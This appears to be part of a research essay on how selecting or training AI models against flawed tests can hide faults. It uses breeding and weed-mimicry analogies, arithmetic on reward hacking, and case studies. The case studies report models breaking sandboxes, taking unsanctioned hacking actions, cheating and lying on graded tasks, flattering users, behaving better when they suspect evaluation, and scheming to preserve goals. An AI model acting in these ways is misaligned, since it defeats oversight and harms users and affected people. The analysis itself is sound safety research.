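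Eicher then tried tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs. Used alone, they lowered value by 0.06, perhaps by temporarily disrupting the population. Evaluators whose tests tracked value better over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but scores fell, and the gain in value narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining these evaluators with adaptive tests and mutation raised value by 0.12 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with no significant change in scores. No other scenario achieved this. Eicher didn't test the three in pairs, so one of them may be unnecessary.

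A simulation without gradient-based training can show that selection is enough to keep deceptive beliefs common, even if no model intends to deceive and no training encourages it. It can't show how quickly this would happen in real models or how such beliefs would arise. In Eicher's simulation, new beliefs come at random from a fixed pool, not from training aimed at the score. Eicher also acknowledges that the simulation simplifies beliefs by treating them as separate items whose effects add up.

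One small experiment combined selection with training. Gilestro trained three lineages of a small language model for six generations, teaching each lineage a new skill in every generation. In one version, a copy of the highest-scoring lineage replaced the lowest-scoring one after each generation. This raised the average score early on, but the final scores were almost the same, at 0.804 with selection and 0.796 without it. Every lineage eventually learned the same six skills, which is probably why selection made little difference by the end. The score measured exactly what Gilestro wanted, so the experiment doesn't test selection on a proxy.

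### Publishing the best of many variants

Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. To find out how much a developer can raise its score by testing several variants and picking the highest scorer, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

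The 17-point gap between the identical copies is luck, since each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer among them gains more points, and part of that gain reflects better quality. The paper's simulation gives conflicting figures, about 100 points for testing 10 variants and about 50 for testing 20, so it is of limited help.

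If a company builds its next model from the winner, any real differences between the variants carry over, but the luck in the winner's score doesn't. The company may not build on the winner, because it doesn't always release the version that was on the leaderboard. Singh's team studied votes and scores, so they couldn't tell what Meta built next.

The same paper reports a separate experiment on training towards the score. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of a similar-sized Llama model on 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

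| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so going from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent against the same opponent equals a gain of about 200 points. The comparison with the leaderboard experiment is rough, because an AI judge picked the winners here, but it suggests that training on a leaderboard's data can raise a score far more than picking the luckiest of many copies.

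Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Several of them work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The flat MMLU scores only partly support their conclusion, because MMLU tests knowledge and wouldn't measure an improvement in conversation, which may be what Arena users were voting for.

### The update that flattered users

Training and selection both played a part in the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including a new use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Geneticists use the term epistasis when the value of one variant depends on which others accompany it, and testing each change separately can't detect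 this kind of dependence.

The decision to launch went wrong partly because OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence that had shaped the model. Its A/B tests measure users' preferences between answers, their patterns of use, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were also used in the new reward signal. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on tests of approval, so OpenAI learned little from the good results. It could have learned more from a test for sycophancy, but the launch process didn't include one.

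The launch was one bad choice, soon reversed, rather than a trend over generations.

### Does reusing a test wear it out?

Researchers worried about selection on test scores long before chatbots. If many teams keep whatever does best on the same test, their models should gradually adapt to the quirks of its questions. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked for this by building new test sets that imitated the originals for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell on the new sets, by 11 to 14 per cent for ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

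The researchers also found that each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one, whereas years of overfitting should have made the gain on the new test smaller. They attributed most of the drop to small differences between the old and new images, although they couldn't rule out a constant loss that affected every model. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a follow-up study of a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The study used fresh test data from the organisers and also found little overfitting.

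More recent results are mostly similar. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on separate validation data with choosing them on the test itself. With 30 combinations of settings to choose from, using the test inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. The ranking of the models didn't change on three of the five benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places.

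That holds when every model has the same advantage. When the team gave it to one model at a time, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival. Private testing on Chatbot Arena created a similar imbalance, because only some companies could choose among many variants. The team also picked its combinations at random, and notes that developers who use each result to design the next candidate might overfit more.

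Two comparisons between public and private questions are also reassuring, but both come from papers introducing new benchmarks, so developers had had little time to select models on the public questions or train on them. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of its benchmark and found almost the same results on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of questions in Greek, found correlations above 0.98.

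*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 20 models that found larger gaps. Some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on a public set of questions than on a closely matched, unpublished set. Such a gap could arise without any selection if the models had seen the public questions in training, and we can't tell these causes apart from the two scores alone.

Testing a model on private questions of the same type as the public ones can show that it memorised the public ones, but not that its high scores never reflected what users need, because the same kinds of answers score well on both sets. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have passed a second A/B test with a new group of users.

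## What survives when models with a visible fault are rejected?

Rejecting models that fail a safety test makes the fault rarer, but some models that pass may have it in a form the test misses. If later models inherit that form, the same test won't remove it, and the results will look as good as if the fault were gone. The newest Claude models do far better than an earlier one on a test for one serious fault, but they also often suspect they are being tested. The published figures don't show how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

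### Testing the same models twice

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, and 20 per cent of them have a fault. A safety test flags 80 per cent of the faulty models and 5 per cent of the sound ones. The developer rejects every flagged model, then tests the rest again.

| | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one test | 40 | 760 | 5% |
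| After a second test, if the first misses were luck | 8 | 722 | 1.1% |
| After a second test, if it never detects the remaining faults | 40 | 722 | 5.2% |

If the test missed the 40 faulty models by chance, the second result is independent of the first, so each model again has an 80 per cent chance of failing, and the faulty share falls to 1.1 per cent. But if they have a kind of fault that the test never detects, all 40 pass again. Their share rises slightly because the test rejects a few more sound models by mistake.

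If the faults are undetectable, the second test flags 38 of the 800 models. It would flag about 40 if all 800 were sound, so the developer would conclude that the fault was gone, although one model in 20 still has it. If the misses were due to chance, the test would flag 70. A developer with 800 models would notice that difference, but one with eight finalists would expect 0.7 flags if the misses were due to chance and 0.4 if the faults were undetectable, which is too small a difference to detect.

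Testing the models' descendants doesn't help either if they inherit the undetectable fault. A developer who continues from a single model has a 5 per cent chance of picking a faulty one, down from 20 per cent without the test. If the chosen model is faulty, every later model has the fault and passes the test unless further training removes it.

The share of models with undetectable faults can also grow. Suppose that in each round of training 20 per cent of the sound models become faulty, a fifth of these undetectably, and that no model loses its fault or gains a second one. If the developer tested the models after each round and rejected those with detectable faults, 29 per cent of the remaining models would be faulty after five rounds, compared with 67 per cent without testing. The test would detect none of the remaining faults.

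Real tests probably miss faults for both reasons. Anthropic checked how well its automated monitoring catches reward hacking during training. In an April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it says the monitoring reliably caught about 90 per cent of the hacks in the trial. Many of the hacks it missed were of recognisable types, such as doing only the part of a task that would be graded. A second run of the same monitoring would probably miss most of them too.

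Something similar happened when Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which rescanning the original 141,000 could not have revealed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, although finding four known incidents is a limited check on whether a scan can find unknown ones.

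### Weeds that came to resemble rice

Rice farmers in China have long weeded their paddies by hand, and one of the weeds they pull is barnyard grass. Its side shoots normally spread at a wide angle, but in some paddies it grows upright, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice. Biologists call this resemblance Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

In 2019 Chu-Yu Ye, Longjiang Fan and colleagues published a genomic study in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that compared upright and spreading barnyard grass from the Yangtze River basin. They estimated that the upright form evolved from the spreading one about 1,000 years ago. The parts of the genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes related to the plant's shape, including LAZY1, which helps control the angle of the side shoots.

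Farmers pulled the plants they recognised as weeds, and the ones they overlooked produced the next year's seed. An upright weed still takes light and nutrients from the rice, so it resembles an undetected fault in a model more closely than the tuskless elephants of Gorongosa do, since those elephants actually lacked what poachers wanted. Farmers can tell the weed from the rice once they flower, but by then the weed has been competing with the crop for weeks.

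The genomes can't show directly that weeding caused the change. Growing upright might also help a plant in a crowded paddy. The upright form also went through a period of low numbers, when chance could have altered its genes. Weeding is still a likely cause, because the resemblance is close at the seedling stage, when farmers decide which plants to pull.

Barnyard grass lives for a single season, so farmers may have weeded it for up to 1,000 generations, with enormous numbers of plants in each. AI developers compare far fewer models over far fewer rounds, so rejecting models is unlikely to gradually produce an elaborate resemblance to a sound one. Rejection could spread a hidden fault quickly only if some candidates already had it, as with tusklessness.

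### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and systems a model can use. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, did so in 3.3 per cent.

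Mythos 5 had already gone beyond its permitted scope in a hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with live internet access and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent would be a major improvement if it carried over to real use.

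However, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The concern is that they may then behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

### Better training, greater capability or selection?

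At least three things could have lowered the sandbox figure to 3.1 per cent: better training, greater capability, and selection of models that pass tests. Each has different implications for how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which neither the 3.1 nor the 96 per cent figure measures.

Anthropic has trained models against this kind of fault before. Its staff found the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview while using the model, rather than through evaluations. Anthropic then added reinforcement-learning tasks that penalised several faults, including gaining access rights the model hadn't been given. It designed the tasks to differ from its evaluations so that better evaluation results would reflect a general change in behaviour.

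Similar training could explain most of the improvement in Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview, still went outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios. Either Anthropic didn't use those tasks for Mythos 5, or the tasks weren't enough to prevent this.

Capability rose too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. A more capable model may have less reason to look outside the sandbox because it can finish the job with what the sandbox provides. But when UK AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, it found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods matter a lot. Greater capability alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall this large, though it could also have made the model better at recognising tests.

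Selection is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic says it doesn't train models directly on its alignment audits, but a company that reads the results before deciding which version to develop further is still selecting on them. Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting training in response to evaluations could make the evaluation results misleading, and it rated this risk as low for Mythos Preview. To estimate the effect for Mythos 5.2, outsiders would need to know how many candidates the company compared, how much they differed, and which tests it used to reject them.

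If some candidates behaved well only when they detected signs of a test, screening would keep them along with the sound ones, because their results would look the same. A model could behave this way without any plan to deceive, if it had learned different habits for situations that look like tests and situations that don't.

A high rate of suspicion doesn't show that this kind of selection took place. Models can learn about AI testing from their training data, and more capable ones may notice more clues. Anthropic reported a similar combination for Sonnet 5, a smaller model. It did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures, and it said it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Training, capability and selection could each contribute to that pattern.

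### How much could awareness explain?

A rough calculation shows how much the measure of test awareness matters. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never goes outside the sandbox when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so in 39 per cent of scenarios, the average for Mythos 5. It would then have to suspect a test in 92 per cent of scenarios to bring its overall rate down to 3.1 per cent.

UK AISI's 96 per cent is above that level, so awareness could in principle account for the whole improvement. But a model can consider that something might be a test without changing course because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published results and gives a stricter measure. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found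 that it had in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

If awareness restrained Mythos 5.2 in only 43 per cent of scenarios, the sandbox figure would fall to about 22 per cent, less than half of the improvement. Neither measure comes from the sandbox test, and the true figure there could be higher or lower. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

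The result for Opus 5.5 is modest evidence that something other than awareness has improved. Awareness shaped Opus 5.5's choices less often than Mythos 5.2's, but Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox almost as rarely. According to Anthropic, awareness was already significant in Mythos 5, yet that model's result was much worse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) offers more direct evidence from an experiment that varied what the model knew. In it, peralice gave two models a programming task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

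| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the sentence. That could reflect a real improvement, or the model may have recognised an obvious trap. Adding the sentence cut its cheating by about four fifths, although a model might also read it as a hint about how the user wants it to behave. The results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

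Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider set of similar traps, cheating in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. After looking more closely at its answers, peralice concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Rejecting models that fall for obvious traps would produce this pattern, in which one visible fault becomes rarer while related faults stay as common. Training models on similar traps could also produce it.

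Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model may see less reason for restraint if it believes nobody real is involved, and more if it thinks its conduct is being scored. The team therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

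XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The rival explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

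It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it nearly always does, the 96 per cent is less worrying, because the model would be equally cautious with real users. If it can tell tests from real use, the test results would be misleading. Some evaluators have made tests harder to detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the simulated scenarios from real use. That work dates from April 2026, seven months before the release of Mythos 5.2, so it can't show whether the newer model could tell them apart.

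## How does gradient-based training change the comparison?

A flawed score does more damage when developers train a model towards it than when they only use it to choose between models. A developer who picks the best of 16 models can only end up with a fault that one of the 16 already has, whereas training can strengthen a rare fault a little at a time over thousands of steps. But gradients also let developers train a model directly on examples of what they want, which no sheep breeder can do. Whether gradients ease or worsen the problem with proxies depends mostly on where the training signal comes from.

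### Two equations for change

The breeder's equation for several traits, ΔZ = G P⁻¹ S, has another form that is easier to compare with training. If the traits follow a bell curve, P⁻¹ S equals the slope of the logarithm of average fitness, which gives Lande's equation:

ΔZ = G ∇ln W

Here W is the population's average fitness. The gradient, ∇, is a list of slopes, one for each trait. Each slope is the rate at which ln W would rise if that trait's average rose. G is still the table of how breeding values vary individually and together.

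Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the parameters like this:

Δθ = −η ∇L

θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss (a number that measures how badly the model is doing), and η is the step size. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, while selection raises fitness.

Both equations multiply a list of slopes by something that sets how far to move. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank builds this likeness into a general law, in which any such change is a slope times a scaling table, plus a bias term and random noise. For animals, the scaling table is the covariance of their traits. Momentum, a common training technique that carries part of each step into the next, belongs in the bias term.

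Frank starts from the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from some members leaving more descendants than others, and the other from changes in the members themselves. Taken literally, the equation puts all of the change in a single model during training in the second part, because a single model has no variation. But as the variation in a population shrinks towards zero, the slopes a biologist would estimate by comparing its members become ordinary gradients. The update then depends only on the slopes and the scaling, however they were obtained.

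Frank states that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It doesn't imply that training a model and hunting sheep will have similar results.

The scaling does matter for proxies, though. In Lande's equation, a negative genetic covariance lets selection on a proxy lower the target, as in the earlier breeder example. Gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size, so a parameter with a slope of zero doesn't change. This might suggest that correlated responses disappear.

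Gradient-based training can still have side effects on behaviour, which is what developers care about, because each parameter affects many behaviours. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its test score is 2a + b, and its honesty is a − 3b. A training step of size 0.1 towards a higher score raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. The score goes up by 0.5 and honesty goes down by 0.1, although the training step used only the test score.

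For small steps, the change in an unmeasured behaviour is the step size times the dot product of the score's gradient and the behaviour's gradient. The dot product is the sum of the products of their matching slopes, and it plays the same role as genetic covariance in sheep. If it is negative, training on the score makes the unmeasured behaviour worse.

### What a gradient adds

Selection can only spread variants that already exist, such as tusklessness in Gorongosa's elephants. Gradient descent doesn't need existing variants, because the training program calculates what a small change to each parameter would do without anyone building a model with that change.

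Gradients also assign credit much more finely. A hunter shoots the whole ram, so genes that have nothing to do with horns die with him. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each of a model's billions or trillions of parameters on every batch of text. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, compare gradient descent with natural selection in an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They estimate that natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information per generation of human ancestors, and that everything had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes.

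What a model learns also stays in its weights. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, emphasises this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most animals, death erases nearly all of these updates, and only the genes pass to the next generation.

Heavy hunting at Ram Mountain lasted about three sheep generations, while a training run can update the same model many thousands of times. Over that many updates, even a weak but consistent pressure has time to take effect.

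Gradient descent also has a disadvantage, because it follows only the local slope. Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks, since genes can change how an organism is built, whereas training sets the parameters of a network whose structure people have fixed.

### Reinforcement learning brings selection back

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from outside the model, such as from a program that runs the code it writes, so the training program can't calculate how the reward would change with each parameter. Training still uses gradients to update the parameters, but those gradients depend on which behaviours the model happened to try.

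Suppose a model games the scoring in 10 per cent of its attempts and does honest work in the rest. Gaming earns a reward of 1.0 and honest work earns 0.6. Each round multiplies each behaviour's share by e^(reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

| Rounds | Gaming | Honest work | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 45% | 55% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 0.94 |
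| 20 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 1.00 |

This rule results when each round maximises the average reward minus a standard penalty for departing from the previous mix of behaviours. Eicher's simulation used the same exponential rule to choose which models became parents. Anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

A small advantage can also make gaming common, given enough rounds. If honest work earned 0.99 and the model at first gamed the scoring only once in 10,000 attempts, gaming would make up 69 per cent of attempts after 1,000 rounds. But if the model never games the scoring, that share stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

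In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derive similar behaviour for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. If one answer in a group of 16 passes a test and the others fail, the training signal is +3.87 for the answer that passed and −0.26 for each of the others. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ, so they contribute nothing to the update, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Hunting likewise has no effect on horn genes if every ram has the same ones.

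When rewards are measured in standard deviations and a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't matter. A response that earns 1.0 by gaming the score is reinforced just as strongly whether honest work earns 0.6 or 0.99, so a tiny flaw in the scoring can affect training as much as a large one.

Real checkers make mistakes, and Rad and colleagues asked how many mistakes training can tolerate. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate:

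dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

J is the share of correct answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors in checking only slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over, and if it is zero, the model drifts. The team tested this by corrupting the rewards while training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python code. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

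That is reassuring about random errors, because a checker only has to be better than chance, but much less so about gaming, where one kind of wrong answer passes far more often than the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 49 per cent are ordinary mistakes, and 1 per cent use a trick that always fools the checker. The checker passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of ordinary mistakes, so J starts at 0.78, well above chance.

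If we apply the exponential rule again, with the pass rate as the reward, the share of correct answers rises to 96 per cent by the seventh round. By then nearly all the remaining wrong answers use the trick, and J turns negative. By round 40, fewer than half of the answers are correct, yet the pass rate has risen throughout, from 51 to 95 per cent. Rad and colleagues allow for J to change during training, and their equation gives the direction at each moment, but a developer who measured J only at the start would have missed the problem.

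Training can't strengthen a behaviour the model never tries, which gives some protection in practice but no guarantee. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. A trick with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would turn up about once in every thousand rounds of 1,000 attempts, so training might end before the model found it. But because behaviours share parameters, learning an easier trick could make a harder one more likely.

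Reinforcement learning reduces variety, as hunting does. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct answer compete and J is positive, the kind that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

### Training on correct answers

Supervised training avoids this contest. The developer supplies a good answer, and training makes it more likely, even if the model would never have produced it on its own. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, then in the simplest case a supervised example pushes it towards that answer with a strength of 1 − p. The average push from basic reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for others, is p × (1 − p). For an answer the model gives once in a million attempts, the supervised push is a million times as strong.

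In the ten-round example, a developer with enough honest solutions could train the model on those. Training would not reinforce gaming, because gaming would never appear in the data, and its share would fall. Breeders can't do the same, because examples of the horns they want would not change a ram's genes.

People can write good training answers for many tasks, but not for tasks they can't do or can't judge. Developers therefore often let a model produce the answers and keep those that pass a test, which is selection again. Suppose answers that game the test always pass and honest answers pass 60 per cent of the time. If the developer repeatedly samples answers, keeps those that pass, and trains the model to reproduce their mix, the share that game the test rises from 10 to 95 per cent in ten rounds. That is even faster than in the reinforcement-learning example, although each round trains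 the model by ordinary supervised learning.

### Rejecting on a test or training on it

Developers can use an alignment test to discard models that fail, or they can reward the model for passing it during training. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that these uses differ in kind, not just in strength.

In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, of which only 10 per cent produce an aligned model. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones will pass, and so will 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

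Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass. Training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10 per cent. MacDermott concedes that the 10 per cent is a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the 50 per cent follows from the arithmetic.

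He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to see it looks up the translation. They use the same test, but only Alice is likely to find a French speaker.

The difference arises partly because training can feed much more information from the test into the model. Choosing one model from 16 takes at most four yes-or-no answers, or 4 bits, because 2⁴ is 16. It also can't make a rare fault more than 16 times as common, so a fault found in one candidate in 10,000 would appear in the chosen model at most 0.16 per cent of the time. Training on pass-or-fail results for 16 answers at every step can feed in up to 16 bits a step, or 160,000 bits over 10,000 steps. Most of those bits may be redundant, but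 training still receives far more of them than selection does, and they can shape the model around the test's blind spots.

The limit applies to each round of selection. A developer who picks the best of 16 models and builds the next 16 from it can use up to 40 bits over ten rounds, and later models inherit any hidden faults picked up along the way. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next. He thinks this still overfits much less than training on the score, which agrees with most of the evidence on reused benchmarks.

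Rejecting models helps only if there are good ones to find. If 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has only about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. A commenter on MacDermott's post doubted that the training ideas would succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, all of them may fail together.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues in reply that training on a test can sometimes be the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times as likely an aligned model is to pass as a misaligned one. In MacDermott's example, that is 1:9 times 9, or even odds. If training on the test makes it useless, training is still better if it raises the share of aligned models above 50 per cent. If aligned models are still three times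 as likely to pass after training, the share only needs to exceed 25 per cent.

The reply suggests that a weak model early in training may be unable to fake the test, so rewarding it for passing could give it good values that persist as it becomes more capable. Training models until one passes would also be expensive. Only 18 per cent pass in MacDermott's example, so a developer would need five or six full training runs on average, and few could afford that for their largest models.

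Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree mainly about whether training on a test improves the model's values or only its results. A developer who has trained on the test can't use it to find out which. Anyone who follows the reply's advice needs a second test and must keep it out of training, so MacDermott's policy seems the safer default.

### What does training select inside one model?

Even within a single model, parts can gain or lose influence. Some AI safety researchers predict what will motivate future AI systems using a framework called the behavioural selection model, in which selection acts on these parts. The parts are called cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside the AI that influence what it does. When a pattern leads to a well-rewarded action, training tends to strengthen that pattern.

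Models with very different motives could earn the highest possible reward. One might want reward for its own sake. Another might want long-term power and pursue reward only so that training doesn't change its goals and people keep using it, which the framework calls scheming. A third might have a mix of narrower habits, such as passing tests when it writes code and flattering people when it chats. These models could behave identically in training, so no one could distinguish them by their reward, but they could act very differently once they have more freedom.

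A flawed reward puts the motive developers intended at a disadvantage. A model motivated to write correct code will lose reward on a faulty test that only incorrect code can pass.

Selection between whole models can have the opposite effect. Developers could offer models high reward for openly harmful behaviour and reject any model that accepts. This would expose a simple reward-seeker, but a capable schemer would refuse in order to stay in use. The check could therefore favour the more dangerous motive. Developers who keep adjusting the training until the results improve may also teach a model to recognise evaluations. The framework's proponents think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

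Real models probably won't have whichever motives would score highest. Training stops well before it would produce them, and much of a model's character comes from the text it learned from first. The order of events also matters, because a model penalised early for a crude cheat may never try a subtler one that would have raised its score.

The framework's lead author has since written that it omits the model's own reflection on what it wants, which could matter more than selection. People's motives depend heavily on thought and culture as well as genes, and the same may become true of AI systems that remember more and communicate with one another. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying which motives a reward would favour than for predicting which ones a model will end up with.

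### The dispute over evolutionary analogies

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a broader comparison with evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to their book, they point out that squirrels hoard nuts without wanting to pass on their genes, and perhaps without knowing that winter is coming. Natural selection favoured the instinct because it happened to work. Humans similarly evolved a taste for sugar rather than a concern for nutrition, and that taste became an unreliable guide to nutritious food when people learned to make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems equally unreliable stand-ins for what developers want, and they see sycophancy as an early case.

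In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans regularly give up chances to spread their genes for other things they value. The second, which is more contested, is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value spreading their genes, the future would not be particularly good.

Pope rejects the inference from humans to AI. Evolution shaped the genes that build a brain and set up its rewards, and each person's brain then learned from its own surroundings. A modern human is therefore a new training run in a new environment, not a system that evolution trained in one environment and released into another, so we can infer little from human behaviour about how a trained AI model would behave in unfamiliar situations. Pope's main target is the "sharp left turn", a predicted leap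 in AI ability after which alignment methods would stop working. He thinks humans leapt ahead because culture let them keep what earlier generations had learned, whereas AI developers already keep a model's learning from one training step to the next.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is too strict. If a precedent counted for nothing whenever we understood its mechanism and that mechanism didn't carry over exactly, most arguments from precedent would fail.

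Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, draws the comparison differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, so engineers take the place of evolution. He accepts that an automated search might still tune the settings of a training run by trying many and keeping the best. That search selects between whole models, and it is the part of AI development that most resembles breeding. Byrnes expects very difficult alignment problems whichever comparison is right.

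*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as the precedent. Breeders choose which behaviour to reward, as developers do, and most dogs rarely attack people unprovoked. The paper argues that gradient descent should do even better, because it adjusts each weight without waiting for a useful mutation and can give a model complex concepts such as human welfare.

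Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same capacity. Evolution had few genes to work with, and in their view a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them real friends. Gradient descent can produce a model that stores enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary. A model could learn to look friendly in every situation that training covers without being friendly.

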